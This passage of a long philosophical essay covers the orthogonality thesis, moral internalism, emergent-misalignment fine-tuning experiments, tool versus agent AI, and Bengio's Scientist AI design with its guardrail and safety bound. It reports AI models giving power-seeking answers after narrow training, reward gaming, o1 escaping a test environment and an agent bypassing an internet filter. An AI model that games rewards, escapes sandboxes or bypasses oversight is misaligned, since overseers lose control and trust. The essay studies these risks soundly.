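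The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip-maximising mind could not rise above its narrow view and see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström replied that if it did, its goal had never been simply to maximise paperclips, but to maximise them until something worthier came along. This answer is consistent, but it means that an agent that revised its final goal after reflection would never count against the claim, because one could always redescribe what its goal had been. The argument is therefore about agents with a fixed scoring function that also governs changes to themselves. The delivery planner is stipulated to be such an agent, but a trained network may not be one.

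The practical disagreement is also smaller than it first appears. Müller and Cannon accept that a highly capable instrumental system could do great damage if people designed or used it badly. They deny only that the standard argument shows a superintelligence would be dangerous.

### Whether knowing what is right must motivate

Moral realists have a reason to expect more from reflection than Häggström does. If there are moral truths, a better reasoner should be better at discovering them, just as it would be better at discovering mathematical truths. Suppose the planner discovers that it is wrong to endanger pedestrians for a quicker delivery. The dispute depends on whether it would then take the ring road.

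Philosophers have long disagreed about whether greater intelligence brings better goals. Socrates argued that nobody does wrong knowingly. Moral internalists partly agree with him, because they think that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something necessarily has some motivation to do it. Externalists think the judgement motivates her only if she also has a separate desire, such as a concern for others or a wish to be good.

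The standard test case is the amoralist. He knows moral theory thoroughly, writes excellent papers on ethics and gives his friends sound advice, but his conclusions never motivate him. Externalists say such a person is possible and internalism is therefore false. Internalists usually accept that someone could behave like this, but deny that he makes moral judgements. They say that when he calls an act wrong, he means only that it is the sort of thing other people call wrong.

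Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, uses this point against the realist's argument, which he draws from earlier work by Häggström. It has four premises:

1. There are objective moral truths.
2. Those truths are knowable.
3. A superintelligence would therefore know them, and would judge that it ought to act accordingly.
4. Anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it.

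If all four are true, a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally. Dung does not dispute that moral truths exist. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 65 per cent of those working on the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned toward moral realism, the view that there are such truths. He also does not dispute that we can know them, since moral scepticism plays only a minor part in current debate.

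Internalism has less support. In the same survey, 41 per cent favoured it and 45 per cent favoured externalism. The argument needs both realism and internalism. The survey's figures for those two views are consistent with anywhere from about 7 to 41 per cent accepting both, but Dung notes that realists are more likely than others to be externalists, which makes the top of that range unlikely. Many internalists also hold only a conditional version, on which a moral judgement motivates people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither. Others think the motivation is real but that stronger desires can defeat it, as when a smoker judges that he ought to quit and lights another cigarette. On either view, the argument fails to establish that the machine would act well.

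Dung then grants the strongest form of internalism and argues that the conclusion still does not follow, because the premise that a superintelligence would make the moral judgement becomes doubtful. Strong internalism is a criterion for when someone counts as judging that an act is wrong, not a prediction that learning ethics will change what they want. If a machine announces that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, the strong internalist concludes that it did not sincerely judge killing to be wrong, but this does not change what the machine does.

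A realist could answer that a machine which cannot make real moral judgements is missing some knowledge, and so does not exceed humans in every field. That may be right, but on the internalist's own account the machine lacks motivation, and Dung argues that this lack has nothing to do with its intelligence. Refusing to call the machine a "superintelligence" would not make it safer, because it would still predict, plan and bring about results better than any human. Bostrom similarly allows that a machine might lack some faculty needed to comprehend moral facts and still be very powerful.

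Dung's reply meets one version of the opposing view less directly. The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested that the ability to respond to morally relevant features of a situation and the ability to respond to other features may have a common root, so that a system could not easily lose one without damage to the rest. He cites cognitive deficits in psychopaths. Dung answers that the thesis separates intelligence from final goals, not from skill at moral reasoning. That is correct if "responding" means recognising what matters. But if it means being motivated by what matters, Railton is proposing that motives and abilities develop together in practice, which only evidence about how systems learn can settle.

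### Changing a system's dispositions by training

Dung offers some evidence from reinforcement learning, where engineers can train a system to excel at maximising almost any reward function, including a pointless one. Some programs trained on video games have learned to collect points indefinitely by moving in circles, instead of playing the game as its makers intended. Dung calls these rewards the systems' goals only in a thin sense, as a way of describing patterns in their behaviour. He leaves open whether a reward as simple as a game score could train a system to handle a wide range of difficult real-world tasks. If only rich and varied rewards can do that, general ability would put some limits on the goals a system could have.

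Today's more capable language models also tend to behave better. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, cite growing evidence that more capable models agree better with human moral intuitions, but they attribute this largely to the great effort developers put into safety training. They add that capable models that never had this training, or had it removed, do not show the same agreement.

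A small amount of further training can undo a model's good conduct. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) started with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already trained to be helpful and harmless. They trained it further on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning to the user. The examples did not discuss ethics or the future of humanity. The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave malicious or power-seeking answers about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model almost never did. The rate was lower on a broader set of questions.

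Models trained on secure code did not change in this way. Models trained on the same flawed code also did not change when the requests explained that the user wanted it for a computer security class. The flaws alone were therefore not enough to cause the change, which seems to have depended on the answers deceiving someone who had asked for help.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, later produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of dangerous sports instead of code. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time, and 99 per cent of the answers were coherent. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion weights, tiny by current standards. Researchers at OpenAI largely reversed the effect with a few hundred examples of good behaviour.

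These experiments are evidence about which combinations of intelligence and goals are likely. Aaronson expects that separating intelligence from decent goals takes some effort. Here it took 6,000 examples, a tiny amount compared with the text the model first learned from. Evidently, a fluent model with pleasant dispositions needs little further training to become a fluent model with nasty ones. But coherence is only a rough measure of ability, and a full comparison would need tests of reasoning and knowledge before and after the training.

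The experiments also count against the idea that an engineer can mix dispositions freely. Betley and colleagues trained a model in one narrow habit, and it developed a broadly unpleasant character. This may be because people who secretly sabotage a customer's software probably have other faults too, and a model trained on human writing could learn the association. If so, some combinations of goals are much easier to produce than others, whatever the level of intelligence.

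None of this settles what a superintelligence would do. The models answered questions, and a hostile answer is weak evidence of a final goal. They also had no opportunity to examine their new dispositions and decide whether to keep them, which Müller and Cannon expect a general intelligence to do. A far more capable system might reject the habits it learned in training or, if Häggström is right, use its abilities to protect them.

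### What people infer from a machine's intelligence

Most people who use these systems have never heard of the orthogonality thesis. Myers and Everett tested whether these users assume it is false, in nine preregistered studies with a total of about 3,900 participants recruited in Britain. In the main studies, participants read about a person called Tom or a machine called OmegaAI, then rated what they expected him or it to be like.

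The most informative studies separated moral competence (knowing moral norms, predicting good and bad outcomes and justifying actions) from moral motivation (wanting to avoid harm, help others and be fair). Myers and Everett also told participants to understand intelligence only as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they may be, which is close to Bostrom's definition. If participants accepted the thesis, a description of high intelligence should have raised their ratings of competence without changing their ratings of motivation.

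People rated agents higher in both moral competence and moral motivation when the agents were more intelligent. In a study with 353 participants, whether the agent was described as high or low in intelligence accounted for about 50 per cent of the variation in ratings of moral competence that other factors in the design did not explain. For moral motivation the figure was 16 per cent, which is still substantial. In another study, 362 people rated an agent before and after a breakthrough that made it far more intelligent. Their ratings of its moral motivation rose by 1.07 standard deviations for a machine and by 0.56 for a human.

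A further 365 people answered a more direct question about how much the increase in intelligence would itself change the agent. They expected it to make the machine and the human more motivated to act morally by almost the same amount (0.92 standard deviations for the machine and 0.89 for the human). So people tended to expect more of machines than of humans under only one of the two ways of asking.

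The participants may have noticed that newer chatbots are both more intelligent and better behaved, and guessed that OmegaAI would be too. Myers and Everett worry that such a guess would be right for the wrong reason, and would mislead people about a capable model whose developer had skipped the safety training. Participants also rated imaginary agents and knew almost nothing about them except their intelligence, so the ratings may overstate how much people would rely on intelligence when judging a real product.

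Greater confidence in the machine's motives did not consistently make people feel safe. People asked directly about the breakthrough expected it to make OmegaAI more trustworthy, by 0.78 standard deviations, but also more dangerous, by 0.46. In the study that compared ratings before and after the breakthrough, perceived danger instead fell slightly, by 0.17.

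## Whether capability can be built without agency

If developers cannot count on intelligence to produce good goals, they could try to build a very capable machine that has none. People would set all the goals, as an ambulance crew gives a route planner its destination. Researchers have proposed versions of this idea for more than a decade, and a recent one includes a mathematical argument for its safety.

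### From tool AI to Scientist AI

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an influential early case for "tool AI" in 2012. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a critical essay by Gwern Branwen, quotes it at length. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A user who dislikes that route can change a setting and look at another. Karnofsky argued that a tool and an agent both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity. The tool then shows the user the calculation, while the agent carries out the action. Because programmers can usually keep these steps separate, he expected that general AI could also run as a tool, and that it would then have no reason to trick anyone.

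The delivery planner would be a tool in this sense if it printed its scores and left the dispatcher to send the van. It would still contain a U, and its advice would still be dangerous if U left out collisions. Displaying an answer also affects what people do. In *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"*, an online discussion of Karnofsky's proposal, a commenter imagined a medical program that chooses its reports by their predicted results. It tells a patient that he will soon die in agony, he kills himself, and the program records a success because the disease is gone. Another commenter replied that such a program still has the structure of an agent. A tool would work out the answer separately from how to present it, so nothing would adjust the wording for its effect on the patient.

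The engineer Eric Drexler applied a similar idea to the whole AI industry in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He described "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each perform a limited task, such as translating a document, designing a chip or developing further services. Together they could do whatever people might want from a superintelligent agent, without anyone having to build a single machine with long-term goals of its own. Drexler did not claim that this would make agents harmless. The online commentary *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as saying that he assumes, rather than debates, the importance of concerns about agents.

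Karnofsky and Drexler mostly discussed how people would arrange and use software. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors asked how to train a general system so that goals do not develop inside it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, called their proposal "Scientist AI" and analysed agency into three "pillars", each a matter of degree:

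- **Affordances** are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is completely paralysed, has none, however intelligent she is.
- **Goal-directedness** is a preference for one outcome over another. A chess program prefers winning to losing. A program that sorts images by fitting the data has no such preference, but it acquires one if its designer makes errors about one category count double.
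- **Intelligence** is knowledge together with the ability to learn and reason.

Bengio and colleagues argue that a system needs intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (ways to act on the world) to pose the dangers they fear, so removing any one would prevent most of those dangers. Their proposed Scientist AI is meant to have no goal-directedness, and its only affordance is to give probabilities in answer to questions. The design does not limit its intelligence. Capability includes bringing about results, so a Scientist AI would be less capable than an agent in that respect. They propose that it predict and plan, and that people or separate software do the rest.

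### A Predictor that has no stake in its answers

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) describes the central component, the Predictor, in detail. The Predictor takes a context *x* and a statement *y* and returns the probability that *y* is true.

Its training data would differ from a language model's. Software would first turn every document into statements that are either true or false. It would mark direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations as facts, and record everything else as a claim, with its source and date. The Flat Earth Society's statement that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward would enter the data as the fact that the society said so in 2025. Even "Hello!", which is neither true nor false, would become usable as the statement that a certain person said it.

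Bengio and colleagues suspect that language models pick up human drives by imitating human writing. A language model that reads a plea for survival learns to continue the plea. The Predictor would instead learn that someone made the plea, and would have to explain why. Whenever the data contain a claim, the Predictor must also consider during training whether it is true, as one possible reason someone made it.

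Suppose, for illustration, that a blogger writes that a certain bank is insolvent. Before the post, the probability of insolvency was 0.02. The blogger would write such a post with probability 0.6 if the bank were insolvent and 0.03 if it were sound. The probability that the bank is insolvent, given the post, is

(0.02 × 0.6) / (0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.03) ≈ 0.29

The post is evidence, and fairly strong evidence, but the Predictor should not simply repeat it. The general target has the same form:

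Q(y|x) ≈ P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Q is the Predictor's answer. P₀ is the prior, the probabilities before any data, and it gives more weight to simpler explanations. Dₙ is a fixed collection of *n* records. The right-hand side is the Bayesian posterior, the probability of *y* given the context and all the records. Nobody can calculate it exactly on this scale, so a neural network approximates it. A second trained model, the Explainer, can help by suggesting intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, and the Predictor then estimates their probabilities.

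Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor honest if its answers depend on the data, the prior and the form of the model, and never on the effects of giving those answers. An honest Predictor can still be wrong if the data are limited or the approximation is poor.

Training therefore must not reward, penalise or select a Predictor for the effects of releasing its answers. Developers must not choose between two versions by checking which one's forecasts came true after release, but they may add those outcomes to the data for a later training run as ordinary records. The Predictor still learns to answer questions about consequences, including those of its own answers, but its score depends only on how closely its answers match the posterior.

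A more formal version of this rule requires training to treat futures the same way if the prior does not distinguish between them. In one of the paper's examples, a number moves left or right one step at a time, and predicting a step to the right makes that step more likely. If left and right are exchangeable, a Predictor that respects the symmetry cannot steer the number towards +5 from every position, because if it pushed right at 3, it would have to push left at −3. It could still steer the number towards zero, which is its own mirror image, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the rule gives no protection in that case.

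The "scaffold", ordinary code that people can read and audit, handles anything that looks like action. It selects which questions to ask, may use other tools, and releases or withholds the answers. Its "guardrail" check uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the risk of a specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

### Forecasting a bank run and causing one

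The difference between predicting an effect and aiming at it is clearest when a forecast can make itself true. Suppose the Predictor publishes its forecast of the chance of a bank run this week, and the bank's depositors read it. If the forecast is below 0.5, they stay calm and the chance of a run is 0.05. If it is 0.5 or higher, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance becomes 0.99. These figures are again illustrative. The last column gives the average squared error of each forecast, a standard measure on which lower is better.

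| Forecast published | Chance of a run afterwards | Accurate? | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | yes | 0.0475 |
| 0.30 | 0.05 | no | 0.1100 |
| 0.70 | 0.99 | no | 0.0940 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | yes | 0.0099 |
| none | 0.05 | – | – |

If asked what would happen if the scaffold published 0.99, the Predictor should answer that a run would be almost certain, and if asked about 0.05, that a run would be unlikely. Both answers describe the world, and neither involves wanting to have or avoid a run.

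But the scaffold has to publish a single number, and either of two numbers would be accurate if published. A speculator who had bet against the bank would publish 0.99, and a central banker would publish 0.05. Each would choose the forecast for its effect, but both would be well calibrated, so no test of accuracy alone would expose the speculator.

The last column shows why Bengio and colleagues forbid training on the results of published forecasts. A system rewarded for low error after publication would do best by forecasting a bank run with probability 0.99, because a nearly certain run is easier to predict than a possible one. It would learn to cause bank runs without being rewarded for causing them. Bengio and colleagues had warned in 2025 that an AI trying to maximise its long-term accuracy might make the world more predictable.

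In the 2026 design, the scaffold chooses between the two accurate forecasts by a written rule, which might be to pick the one with the lower risk of harm. The guardrail would lead to the same choice. It measures risk in log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). Compared with publishing nothing, publishing 0.99 raises the log-odds of a run from −2.9 to 4.6. That is an increase of about 7.5, so a guardrail with a limit of 1 would withhold the forecast. Publishing 0.05 doesn't raise the log-odds, so the guardrail would allow it.

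So the system as a whole does act toward a goal, preventing a bank run, but people wrote that goal down and an auditor can read it. As an alternative, the 2025 paper proposed asking how likely a run would be if nobody saw the forecast. That question has only one correct answer, 0.05, but in other cases publishing the answer could make it false.

### What the safety bound says

Training is partly random, so it might produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues try to limit the chance of this. The designers first name a harmful event, such as the system's escape from human oversight. A Predictor is dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of that event by more than a chosen amount, compared with releasing no answers at all. The argument then groups all possible Predictors into bands, according to how far their answers differ overall from the honest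 posterior. At every step of training,

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share within a band. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor after training would be at most one in a million. If C were a billion, the bound would be 1, which would give no reassurance.

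The proof takes a few lines of algebra, so the case depends on the reasons for thinking R and C are small. R should be small because serious harm usually requires many errors in the same direction. The paper's example is a Predictor that acts as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To let the chatbot severely harm 100 users, it might have to approve 100 harmful messages to each of them. If one Predictor in 100 made any particular error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. C should be small because training does not reward the harm, and so does not directly favour the Predictors that would cause it.

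Bengio and colleagues say that the tiny number is only an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence. This matters because errors in a neural network often share a cause. A Predictor that failed to recognise one style of manipulation might approve all 10,000 messages for the same reason, and the share of dangerous Predictors would then be nearer to one in 100. When Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code, this narrow training also changed its behaviour in conversations about unrelated subjects. GPT-4o had first learned to imitate human writing, which the new design is meant to avoid, so the experiment does not show that R is large. But it is a reason to measure R before relying on the bound.

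The bound is also limited in scope. It covers a Predictor whose errors add up to the pursuit of a harmful goal, but not mistakes that result only from too little data or computing power. It uses the posterior to measure danger, so it doesn't protect against hazards that the data do not reveal. It also assumes that nobody has rigged the prior or the data to steer the answers, and that the honest posterior is itself safe behind the guardrail over a whole period of use. Showing that each release is safe is not enough to establish this, because many small risks can add up. The bound applies to a single Predictor, not to several that interact.

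Much of the design is a list of requirements. Bengio and colleagues have no finished algorithm for sorting text into facts and claims. They require a training objective that only the honest posterior can satisfy perfectly, and a training process that follows the rule about consequences. They admit that an outsider would find it hard to tell from the Predictor's answers whether the process follows that rule. They also assume that plain factual statements will keep their intended meaning in subjects where almost all the data are claims. They cannot calculate R or C. Researchers could refute a low estimate of R by finding many dangerous Predictors in a narrow band, but a failed search would not confirm the estimate.

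A network can also hold knowledge that it does not express. The Explainer is meant to express the Predictor's reasoning in sentences that people can examine, but Bengio and colleagues say this only partly solves the problem. Anyone who doubts the argument about C can rely on a simpler result. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the honest posterior, so if the posterior is safe behind the guardrail, the Predictor is too. But real systems have limited computing power, and this result does not cover the imperfect Predictors that training produces along the way.

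### Whether agents would win the competition

Even a safe and accurate Predictor might find few buyers. Gwern argues that people want results, not advice. Drivers, for example, would rather be taken to their destination than be given perfect directions and have to drive. An agent is also faster than a tool because it doesn't have to wait for a person. If human approval takes half the time of each trade at an investment firm, even an infinitely fast program could only double the firm's speed, while a rival that removed the human could go much faster.

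Human supervision can also stop being useful. Gwern describes chess tournaments in which people played with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, sometimes mistakes as trivial as a slip of the mouse. Similarly, people can stop checking any tool whose advice is usually good. If they carry out its every recommendation, the tool has much the same effect on the world as an agent.

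Chai and Railton cite a 2025 survey by IBM and Morning Consult in which 99 per cent of 1,000 developers of business AI were exploring or developing agents, though exploring them commits a company to very little. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) gives a more informative figure. It reports that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above a billion dollars were scaling up agents, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier. These figures support Gwern's prediction that firms will choose agents, but they do not show whether agents make firms more profitable.

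Bengio and colleagues reply that a system can act even if its Predictor does not. The scaffold can search databases, run code or even consult an untrusted agent, while the Predictor only estimates probabilities. On this view, the real competition is between agents with a trustworthy guardrail and agents without one. A guardrail is much faster than a human supervisor, which weakens the argument from speed. But it still costs money, especially since Bengio and colleagues said in 2025 that it must be at least as capable as the agent it checks. A firm willing to take the risk could save that money by going without one.

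The 2025 paper compares the race to build agents with the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which each side risked general ruin for an advantage, and concludes that only global coordination can end such a race. A safe way to obtain most of the benefits would make an agreement easier, because governments would have less to give up. That hope is reasonable, but the paper still concedes Gwern's main economic point that, without some agreement, the pressure to build agents would remain.

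*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that developers may get agents whether or not they want them. It argues that training a system to be more effective tends to make it more driven, and cites OpenAI's o1, which escaped its test environment to fix a broken test. Bengio and his co-authors largely agree that this happens with today's methods. They propose changing the training so that nothing rewards a system for what it brings about.

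### Whether a system has to act in order to become intelligent

A deeper objection is that a system without agency would also be less intelligent. Gwern offers a short proof that an agent can always match a tool. An agent can choose to only answer questions, performing as well as the tool, and it can do better whenever action helps. The proof assumes that the agent has had enough experience to learn when acting is useless. It also compares only performance, and an agent that could behave like a tool might not do so when its goals gave it a reason to act.

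Gwern's examples are more persuasive than the proof. A medical trial that adjusts as results come in can often stop after enrolling a fraction of the patients a fixed trial would need, and can concentrate on the treatments whose effects are hardest to measure. Learning systems also benefit from choosing which data to study and how long to spend on each problem. Gwern even counts a network's selection of which parts of an input to focus on as a kind of action. This is a very broad use of the word, because such a selection serves only to improve an answer and requires no preference about the outside world.

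Chai and Railton give the objection a broader basis. They argue that acting on an expectation is always also an experiment, because the result may show the expectation was wrong. The earliest organisms had to solve problems of survival by acting, and intelligence and agency then evolved together. Chai and Railton find the same connection in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Its developers report that it improved as they removed human input, and that it discovered moves no person had taught it. Chai and Railton therefore expect agency to become increasingly central to AI research.

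Bengio and his co-authors accept that inquiry needs experiments but deny that the inquirer needs goals of its own. In their 2025 account of research without agents, the Scientist AI keeps a range of competing theories and proposes the experiments that would best distinguish between them. If two theories of a disease are equally likely, an experiment for which they predict opposite results with certainty yields one bit of information, while one for which they make the same prediction yields none. Humans carry out the experiments and add the results to the data. The 2026 paper applies a similar rule to tools: a component may learn to choose searches or simulations, but it must be judged by how well it improves the approximation to the posterior, not by its effect on the world.

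The rule is not automatically safe, because tampering with an experiment might be the easiest way for a system that seeks information to get a clear result. The design therefore needs some protection against the side effects of seeking information, as well as against the system pursuing goals of its own. Bengio and colleagues propose to exclude such tampering from the experiments the system can consider, and to have another copy of the Scientist AI check for dangerous proposals.

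AlphaZero shows that acting can be an excellent way to learn a board game, where the rules are exact and mistakes do no harm, but not that every capable system has to learn this way. Language models acquired much of their knowledge by predicting text that people had already written, and the protein program that Chai and Railton decline to call an agent makes valuable discoveries possible. However, post-training has contributed a growing share of recent progress, and during it models do learn from the results of what they try. A Predictor trained only on stored records might fall behind in subjects where few people have recorded their experiments. It would also depend on human agency, because people had to run the experiments that produced its data.

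### Taking the tools away

Developers can also try to separate capability from agency after building a system by disconnecting its tools, as OpenAI did in September 2026. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that an agent in a training run bypassed an internet filter on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and announced a pause on all other training, testing and operation of its most capable models that involved tools, broadly defined. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (Associated Press, 2026) instead connects the pause with incidents earlier in the summer. OpenAI says it will resume training only when it is confident that additional safeguards are in place.

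The pause reduced the models' affordances but did not change the other two pillars. Disconnecting a tool does not alter a model's weights, so the model keeps its knowledge, its planning skill and any goals it acquired in training. If OpenAI reconnects the tools, the model can immediately act again. The Scientist AI design is meant to be safer in this respect, because a Predictor without goals would have nothing to pursue if someone gave it internet access.

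A model without tools can still influence the people who read its answers. Bengio and colleagues point out that even a system confined to an isolated computer has some ways of acting through its human operators. The pause is therefore evidence that a company can quickly remove most of a system's means of acting, but it does not show that the system has stopped being an agent.

### People who turn a Predictor into an agent

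A user can add agency back to the Scientist AI with very little code, as Bengio and colleagues describe in their 2025 paper. The user asks it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, has another program do it, reports what happened, and asks again. This loop pursues the goal, though the Predictor need not change and still gives honest answers about what would work.

The same thing could happen by accident. *Tools want to become agents*, a short online essay, imagines asking an AI tool for the best plan that uses the resources its owner controls. The tool itself may be the most powerful of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it act, and an honest answer would include that recommendation. Bengio and his co-authors also accept that the risks of agency could return when people ask their system for plans.

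People can also misuse a system that is not an agent. A user could ask the Predictor how to make a biological weapon or which false stories would sway an election, and accurate answers would make it more dangerous. The 2026 safety bound explicitly excludes deliberate misuse. Bengio and his co-authors propose using a second copy of the system to screen questions and answers for harm, but they say technical measures alone cannot deal with these risks, and they also call for laws and international treaties.

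*Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, the online commentary that quotes Drexler, treats this danger as too general to be much of an objection to any particular design. People who know how to build a safe and capable system can probably use the same methods to build an unsafe one. That is a fair defence of research on Scientist AI, but it also limits what the research can achieve. With this design, whoever writes the scaffold and sets the guardrail chooses the goals, which would otherwise be in the trained network, where nobody can easily read them. The central banker and the speculator could both use the same honest Predictor, and the speculator would learn from it exactly which forecast would start the run.

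## How humans choose against their biological programming

Natural selection produced highly capable agents without anyone writing down a goal for them. It shaped people for survival and reproduction, but people use condoms, take vows of celibacy, go without food and die for causes. If humans can overrule their programming, perhaps a sufficiently intelligent machine could overrule its own. That inference depends on what "programming" means in an organism and what happens when a person acts against it.

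### What natural selection built

A gene becomes more common if its carriers leave more surviving offspring than their rivals do. In *The Robot's Rebellion*, the cognitive scientist Keith Stanovich (2004) defines a gene's success as only a growing share among its competitors. Genes have no aims, and the biologist Richard Dawkins (1976) calls the language of purpose a metaphor in *Memes*, the closing chapter of *The Selfish Gene*. When biologists say that genes "try" to spread, they mean only that the genes that exist today tend to be those whose effects helped them spread.

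Organisms have aims, but spreading their genes is rarely one of them. No early human could have calculated which meal or which mate would lead to the most grandchildren. Hunger, lust and fear made the calculation unnecessary, because under the conditions in which these drives evolved, people who acted on them usually left more descendants. The drives are proxies for reproduction. In the decision formula, a human's U has terms for sweetness, sex and safety, and usually none for copies of genes. The online essay *Thou Art Godshatter* imagines agents that care only about genetic fitness. They would have sex only to reproduce, and would not bother with sex that involved birth control.

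A proxy works only while circumstances stay roughly the same. A liking for sweetness led people to ripe fruit, which fed them. The sweetener sucralose satisfies the same liking but provides almost no energy. Similarly, a moth that circles a lamp until it dies is following tendencies that served its ancestors well on nights without lamps. We would not call this rebellion, so departing from what selection favoured is not by itself evidence of reflection.

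### The claim that humans can rebel

Dawkins ended *The Selfish Gene* with the sentence "We, alone on earth, can rebel against the tyranny of the selfish replicators." Replicators are things that get copied, such as genes. He thought people could rebel because they have conscious foresight, the capacity to simulate the future in imagination. His example is a "conspiracy of doves", an agreement among all members of a population not to fight. The agreement would make everyone better off, but natural selection cannot preserve it, because a single fighter among peaceful neighbours would win every contest and leave more offspring. People can see the long-term benefit and work out together how to make the agreement hold.

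This claim is more modest than the word "rebel" suggests, since foresight of this kind can serve self-interest. Dawkins hoped that people are also capable of disinterested altruism, but he said he would not argue for it.

Steven Rose, Leon Kamin and Richard Lewontin accused Richard Dawkins of first claiming that genes determine behaviour and then bringing in an immaterial free will to escape the consequences. Dawkins replied in the 1989 edition of *The Selfish Gene* that genes exert a statistical influence, which other influences can modify, override or reverse. As an example, he said his critics presumably agreed that sexual desire evolved and had no trouble curbing their own when social life required it. Such restraint doesn't require an immaterial free will, because a brain that genes helped to build is capable of it.

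Stanovich developed the idea into a theory of why such a brain would evolve. In her review of *The Robot's Rebellion*, Susan Blackmore explains the theory by comparing genes' control over behavior to a leash. A bacterium's genes can specify almost exactly how it responds to each circumstance. The engineers who sent a robot to Mars could not control it that closely because their signals took too long to arrive, so they gave it general goals and a flexible intelligence. Long-lived animals in changing surroundings pose a similar problem, and in humans the leash has become very long.

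According to Stanovich, people have automatic mental systems, including hunger, thirst, sexual response and some built-in habits of reasoning. They also have analytic reasoning, which evolved too but can override the automatic systems. He adds that people have interests of their own, such as staying alive and being happy, which differ from spreading their genes. Even having children does not copy the parent, because a child receives a random half of a parent's genes, and by the fifth generation the overlap is only one thirty-second.

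Genes control human behaviour only loosely, as if on a long leash, which explains how people could come to have goals that selection never favoured. This does not show that reasoning guides people whenever they pursue such goals. Loose control leaves room for analytic thought, but also for evolved responses that misfire, as when a moth is drawn to a lamp.

### Wanting to want something else

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order from second-order desires. Teaching notes from Pomona College set out his definitions. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke a cigarette. A person's will is whichever first-order desire moves her to act. A second-order desire is a desire to have some first-order desire, and a second-order volition is a person's desire for a particular first-order desire to be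 her will.

A person can have a second-order desire without a second-order volition. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving to understand it. The doctor has a second-order desire for the craving, but no second-order volition, because he does not want the craving to lead him to take the drug.

Frankfurt thinks second-order volitions are what make someone a person. He calls a creature without them a "wanton". *Frankfurt's Theory*, from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, quotes him as saying that a wanton's essential characteristic is that "he does not care about his will". On this view, all non-human animals are wantons, and so are small children and some adults. A wanton can still be clever and can think carefully about how to get what he wants. If the delivery planner had desires at all, it would be a very able wanton, because nothing in it evaluates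 its own U.

Frankfurt's main illustration compares three drug addicts who all take the drug. The unwilling addict hates his craving and struggles against it, and when he fails, he can say that it moved him against his will. The wanton addict may also have conflicting desires, but he doesn't care which one he acts on. The willing addict is pleased with his addiction and would try to restore it if it faded. Frankfurt thinks that none of the three has free will, because even the willing addict has the will he wants only by luck. But he thinks the willing addict takes the drug freely, since he acts on a desire he endorses.

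An observer could not tell these people apart from their behaviour alone. Similarly, two people who refuse a meal may differ in the way Frankfurt describes, with only one of them overruling a desire to eat.

### Contraception, celibacy, fasting and dying for a cause

Each familiar example of choosing against biology can be read in two ways. The person may reflect on a drive and overrule it, or one evolved drive may outweigh another, with reflection adding little except perhaps an explanation afterwards.

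Dawkins counts every use of contraception as a small rebellion. In *Two-Track Minds*, a review of Stanovich's book, the philosopher Ronald de Sousa (2004) even concedes to the Pope that condoms are "against Nature". But a couple who use a condom satisfy their lust rather than overrule it, because lust is a desire for sex, not for pregnancy. If they delay having a baby in the hope of promotion, the second reading can explain that too, as a wish for status outweighing a wish for children. Parents who space their births may even raise more children to adulthood than they otherwise would. The first reading fits better when a couple long for a child but decide against having one, perhaps because both carry a gene for a grave disease. Contraception is therefore excellent evidence that people's goals have separated from reproduction, though it usually does little to show that reflection caused the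 separation.

Celibacy, by contrast, requires resisting lust, often for decades. Dawkins observes that a gene for it would soon disappear, except in special cases such as the social insects, so he looks for an explanation in culture. He coined the word "meme" for a unit of culture that spreads by imitation, such as a tune, a fashion or a religious rule. If marriage took up time that a priest would otherwise spend influencing young people, celibate priests would pass on their way of life more effectively than married ones, and the rule of celibacy would spread. He offers this only for the sake of argument, but it adds the possibility, which neither reading covers, that a priest could be free of his genetic programming and still follow a program he absorbed from other people.

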